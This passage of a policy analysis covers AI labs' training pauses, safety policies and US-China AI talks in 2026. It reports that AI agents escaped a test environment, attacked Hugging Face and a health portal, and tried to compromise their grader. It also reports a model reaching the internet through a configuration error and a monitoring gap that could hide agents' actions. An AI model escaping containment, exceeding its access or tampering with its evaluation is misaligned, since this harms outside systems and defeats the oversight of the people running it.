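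The usual reply is that the most valuable internal uses, such as running thousands of AI researchers at once, would still need large data centres, so inspectors could look for them in the same way as for secret training. This seems right for uses on that scale, but a few copies of a model might be enough to plan a cyberattack or design a weapon. Baker and colleagues think only chip security features and network taps might detect such small uses, by showing that a model never leaves approved chips and that inspectors know about everything it does there. Neither technology is ready for use against a government, so a treaty signed soon could limit large training runs much more reliably than the private use of existing models.

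## What AI companies have done under competition

No treaty on frontier AI is in force, so each company decides how careful to be. We can test whether competition erodes safety by looking at the companies' written policies, how much time they spend on testing, and when they have slowed down.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company's models need. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

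Whether this is reasonable depends on the danger. If a rival's model already helps anyone plan a cyberattack, OpenAI protects few people by making its own model refuse. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, a second careless company increases the danger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which Frontier Voices' web page *Competition* calls the policy's core pledge. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus withdrew the pledge for close races, where it mattered most because the models of Armstrong and others predict the least safety there.

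A company that pauses alone can reduce the risk, as it does in Gan's model, although a defender of continued development could rightly object that the pause lets less careful rivals take the lead.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an older, contrasting promise in OpenAI's Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI itself judges whether a project qualifies.

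Frontier Voices also describes a case in which one company refused a government's terms and a competitor then made a deal. In February 2026 the US Department of War blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, then made a deal with the department the same week. The deal reportedly included terms the department had refused Anthropic, so OpenAI may not have given up any safeguard to get it. Even so, a company considering a similar refusal now knows that a competitor may take the contract.

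### Less time for testing

The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

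Both reports rely largely on anonymous sources, and days of testing are a crude measure of quality, since an automated test can cover in an hour what once took people a week. But OpenAI did not deny that testing time had shrunk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a more serious claim, reported by the New York Times in September 2026, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

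### From the July incident to the first pauses

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a July hacking incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading their test. Anthropic found similar but less severe incidents involving its own models.

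Anthropic and OpenAI had both already called for a way to slow down together. Anthropic did so on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI followed about a week later, proposing an international body able to slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. The Next Web's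 *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders. The total soon passed 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

Altman had already said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training when Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, no company would pause alone. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's caution to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the threshold that OpenAI calls "Critical" for cyberattacks. OpenAI had stopped part of its reinforcement learning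 (training by trial and error) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) compared that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison is flawed mainly because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

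### Amodei's essay and his rivals' answers

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those in July could be able to take over the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

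Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can, so he expected an extra year or two of research to reduce the risk greatly. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
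2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Training at full speed while releasing less may reduce misuse by customers, but it does not slow the internal progress that worried Amodei.

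The essay also makes slowing down depend on rivals. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's statement that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. This condition resembles the new one in Anthropic's policy, but it applies to countries instead of companies. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that without a number, people can use "get ahead first" to object to every proposal for slowing down.

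### A second pause and the White House Accord

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after teams of OpenAI's own agents tried to break out of its test environments and exposed new flaws. During the pause, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

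On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unauthorised hacking
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work
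- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the results and see that problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards, and Amodei called the Accord "a start". But it is voluntary and has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. If companies choose their own auditors, an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Because the Accord sets no limit on speed, Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

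The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent. It was still competing for customers while its training was paused.

### October to December

OpenAI made some progress on its promise about evaluators. On 22 October, METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, reported the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluators.

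Anthropic went further on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes a second essay in which Amodei postponed pretraining of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, though smaller research projects continued. He also called for a federal law that would let a regulator block the release of models it considered too dangerous.

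Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. OpenAI has also suggested measuring progress by how well its models predict text after pretraining. This measure would probably miss much of what models gain from reinforcement learning, the part of training that OpenAI paused in August. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that the company will find it hard to get every developer to agree on any method.

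### Who slowed down, and why

Most of what the companies produced in these months was statements, such as the letter, the essays and the endorsements. The embedded evaluators and the controls in the Accord are commitments, but a company could honour both while training as fast as before. Only a few actions changed the speed of training or release:

| Period in 2026 | Company | What it delayed | Reason |
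|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Its agents' attack, and Astra's possible cyber capabilities |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Followed breaches by its own models |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Its own model had reached the internet |
| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own internal tests |
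| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship, for at least six weeks | Safeguards below the standard it wanted |

None of these reasons is that a rival had slowed down. The companies did learn from one another's accidents, since Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing without a government depends on companies matching a rival's restraint, not just reacting to its accidents.

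Most of the delays were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, so they show that a company will slow down when it loses little by doing so. Anthropic's six-week delay is a harder test of a company's willingness to slow down, but Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model at the time, so it could wait with less risk to its position than a follower could. Outsiders also cannot check the length of the delay, because they never saw the original schedule.

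### Did rivals use the pauses to catch up?

Chinese developers seem to have fallen further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites estimates that the gap was three to six months in September and up to nine months in late November. It attributes the change to tighter controls on chips and to American companies' efforts to prevent distillation, in which others train on their models' answers. Even if Chinese developers had gained all 25 days of OpenAI's pauses, the gap would have shrunk by less than a month, which is too small a change to detect with estimates this rough.

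The effect of a longer slowdown would depend on what companies delayed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each release for another six months, Chinese developers would wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. Limits on American companies' computing power would reduce their lead, though in ChinaTalk's view probably not eliminate it.

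Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. The release is not evidence that Anthropic was trying to overtake OpenAI, because a company can't build a new model in two days. If a rival did use the pause to get ahead, the results would appear months later and would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

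The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, restricts agreements between competitors, so a company is free to slow down on its own. But Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint promise to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Felstead (2026) had raised the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. The law could also hinder pacing without any agreement, because companies would need to see each other's internal progress and competition authorities are wary of rivals that share their plans. Embedded evaluators might help if they could confirm that a company was keeping its word without revealing the details.

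Others think the companies want an exemption for their own benefit. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

Even a law could favour the leading companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford the regulation Amodei wants. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator, which few start-ups could match. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the company that is winning decide how to slow down.

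A fairly simple way to address the concern about start-ups is to apply the rules only to companies training the most powerful models. The concern about the leader is harder to address, because if every company had to slow down by the same amount, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader gives up its lead. If Anthropic supported a rule like that, its critics would have a much weaker case. But a company can profit from a rule that is still worth having, so we can't tell from its motives whether the rule would make people safer.

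### Why one episode cannot establish the cause

The pauses came soon after the incidents, and OpenAI named its incidents as the reason, but other developments in the same months could each have made a company more cautious. New models were reaching dangerous levels of cyber capability, the White House was planning to vet models before release, employees were organising, and Anthropic was preparing to go public, which it did on 19 November. Two companies may also pause in the same month without reacting to each other, because their models became capable of the same dangerous behaviour at about the same time.

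The evidence for erosion has the same weakness. Anthropic dropped its pledge while competition was intense, but nobody can observe what it would have done without competitors. The public record is also selective, because a company has more reason to announce a pause than to announce that it sped up while a rival was waiting.

An accident at only one company would be more informative, especially if its rivals' models were clearly incapable of causing a similar one. If the rivals slowed down only after that company did, that would be some evidence that they were matching its slowdown. To measure this, researchers would need to know when each company had planned to start its training runs, how much computing power it had set aside, and what it changed after the accident. Embedded evaluators could start recording this information before the next incident.

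## What governments have agreed

Companies cannot bind their foreign competitors, so slowing AI development worldwide would take an agreement between governments. We can judge each step towards such an agreement by which governments take part, what they promise, how others can check that they keep their promises, and what happens to a government that doesn't.

| Step | Who is in | What they promise | Checks | On breach |
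|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together | None | Nothing |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China, plus 16 companies | Cooperation, and safety policies from the companies | Companies report on themselves | Nothing |
| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or the UK | Inclusive and sustainable AI | None | Nothing |
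| India summit, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation, largely on access to AI | None | Nothing |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Shared methods for testing models | Members compare results | Nothing |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All UN members, though the US opposed the panel | Regular scientific reports and discussion | None | Nothing |
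| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | The US and China | To discuss risks and communicate about incidents | None published | Nothing published |
| US–China military understanding, 2026 | The US and China | Human involvement in military decisions | None published | Nothing published |

None of these steps limits how fast anyone develops AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it, but it mainly protects human rights and exempts national security, and China has not joined.

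### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

The American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley declaration, which included a warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits covered more subjects, such as jobs, energy and access for poorer countries, and focused less on catastrophe. By the India summit, membership had roughly tripled, which was easier because the declaration required so little of members.

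The safety institutes do more practical work. Their staff test models and compare methods, and inspectors would need that expertise under any agreement that covered capabilities. But the institutes' network does not include China, and its members have no power over a company that refuses them access.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel could give rivals a common account of the risks, though the United States voted against appointing its members. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council to go further in September 2026. He wanted governments to first agree on something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then set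 up a global alert system. A day earlier Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

China has started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries a share in AI. It began in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. One founding member, Pakistan, warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny others technology. A coalition that restricts access to chips would have to address that complaint before many of these countries would join.

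### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed under Trump in New York in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, describes these exchanges as part of consultations on trade. Bessent and He also lead the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could easily delay the work on AI.

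On 25 September the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the results of Xi's state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets its wording beside the Chinese government's:

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
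| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American and Chinese governments seem to mean the same thing. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint.

More seriously, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

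### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

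The next day Trump announced that the two would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about what they would be or when they would be negotiated.

Bessent was a little more specific. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These promises differ, since a drone that chooses its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report,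 adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

The promised round of the dialogue was apparently a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, dates it to 27 November and says the two governments had confirmed it. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that the meeting took place or produced anything. It may have happened privately, or the governments may have postponed it or treated the Shenzhen talks as the exchange they had promised. A private meeting could have been useful, but outsiders cannot yet count it as progress.

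### What an incident channel needs

If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power station's computers, the Chinese government would have to judge quickly whether this was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. A government can pass on only what it knows, and even the company involved may not know at first. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. California has required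 developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but it normally allows them 15 days. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though an AI system that deceived its developers without breaching a network might not count as one.

The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health data portal. A similar breach in China would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. With a low threshold, staff could receive so many notices that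 they stopped treating them as urgent, but the channel could go unused until a crisis if the threshold were high.

Finally, Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff to answer messages, perhaps at its existing AI safety institution. Those staff would need the authority to share evidence, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. If China thinks there is a 50% chance that an intrusion was deliberate, a bare denial should not change that estimate. But if the United States could supply convincing technical records after 80% of accidents, and could forge them after only 10% of attacks, receiving such records should lower China's estimate to about 11%. The records might also reveal how the model works or how the company protects its systems, and Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect such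 information.

Beijing suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023 but used the channel little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The suspension is a reason for caution, because a political dispute can close a hotline when an accident is most likely to look like an attack.

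Contacts between the two armed forces have since increased. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents is moving slowly, partly because American officials disagree. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident will probably be harder, because these talks concern ships and aircraft, which both sides can see.

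### Do the governments see a race to superintelligence?

American officials openly say they are in a race, including in the title of the White House's 2025 AI plan. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". The same week, Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

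But these remarks are easy to misread. "SI" now means any AI, so an "SI race" is not necessarily a race to build machines far more capable than people. Trump said he would refuse regulations that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", which suggests he was thinking at least partly of markets. His remark about winning resembles the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain lasting dominance, but one sentence at a press conference is weak evidence of a policy.

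Chinese policy documents put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027. China's 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030, but neither this goal nor the adoption target requires superintelligence.

Several Chinese experts rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said development matters above everything else, according to the Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* (DonanımHaber). He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy,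 proposed safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thought AI had already begun to improve itself, but too preferred supervising models to slowing development.

These experts advise the government but do not speak for it. Public documents would also omit any secret programme, as they did the Soviet biological weapons programme. With those reservations, the evidence suggests that American leaders want to keep a general lead in AI, while Chinese leaders want to catch up and depend less on American technology. It only weakly supports the claim that either government is trying to build superintelligence first.

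Even so, the result may not be much safer. American companies are trying to build more capable systems as fast as they can, and a government that wants to stay ahead has little reason to stop them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel reported by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Chan is more hopeful because he thinks the American lead gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. Both could be right, since a lead may make the country ahead feel secure enough to talk and the country behind less willing to accept limits that preserve the gap.

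### Export controls and bargaining power

Unlike the agreements above, export controls require licences and carry legal penalties. But they are unilateral and are meant to hold China back. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

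Singapore was also among nine partners that had just signed an American declaration on protecting AI supply chains. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) lists Australia as another and reports that China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive "small circles". UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* reports that Australia agreed days later to hold its own AI dialogue with China, so countries can evidently belong to an American supply-chain group and still talk to Beijing about safety.

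The controls could help or hinder an agreement. They widen the American lead, which in some models lets the leader take more care. They also give the United States something to trade, because looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The United States could, for example, offer more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them.

This bargaining power may not last. Trump has said that if the United States will not sell chips to China, China will make them. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, while they developed their own. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Suppose China values access to American chips at 10 today and avoiding inspections at 6, and the value of access falls by 30% a year as Chinese chips improve. Access would still be worth 7 in a year, but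 only 4.9 in two years, when China would no longer gain by accepting inspections in return. If Bessent is right about how far behind Chinese chips are, the value will fall more slowly and Washington will have longer to make a deal.

China can put pressure on the United States too. It has suspended its ban on exporting several minerals used in semiconductors and weapons, but only until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Each government may prefer to use its leverage on tariffs and supplies, which would leave it little to exchange for limits on AI. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its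 technological advantage. China has little reason to accept limits on those terms unless it fears the risks enough or gets something in return.

### Does dialogue lead to limits or replace them?

These talks may build the trust a later agreement would need. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she expected no breakthrough in November but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before anything goes wrong.

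An incident channel can build trust because using it is embarrassing. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50% chance that China is cautious, and that a cautious government would report 80% of its serious incidents while a racing one would report 30%. After one honest report, its estimate should rise to 73%, which is above the two-thirds needed in the first trust dilemma described earlier. If it instead discovers that China concealed an incident, its estimate should fall to 22%, so the channel could also destroy trust.

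The other reading is that dialogue lets leaders appear to act while avoiding limits. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy exactly where it was, and claimed that China agreed. His administration then announced a dialogue that required neither country to change its policy. But talks can only replace limits that were otherwise likely, and Trump had rejected international control of AI before the dialogue began. The dialogue may have relieved some public pressure for regulation, though nobody has shown that it did.

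Both readings predict more meetings in 2027, so the number of meetings will not settle the matter. They differ on other events:

| In 2027 | If dialogue builds trust | If dialogue replaces limits |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | The two sides agree on one and name staff | It stays vague |
| An embarrassing accident | The responsible government reports it promptly | The other side learns of it from the press |
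| Rules at home | Both governments require incident reports and tests before release | Leaders cite the talks as a reason to wait |
| Promised guardrails | At least one becomes a written commitment that the other side can check | They remain general statements |

In a Caixin column on the dialogue, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would be a good early test because each country could write these requirements into its own law without revealing secrets or giving up chips.

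So far the record fits the second reading slightly better, since two summits and the preparatory talks have produced no published definition, procedure or limit. But only a few months have passed, and modest results this early are also consistent with the first reading. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A working incident channel is therefore a more realistic aim for 2027 than a limit on development, if the talks continue after the trade truce ends in January.
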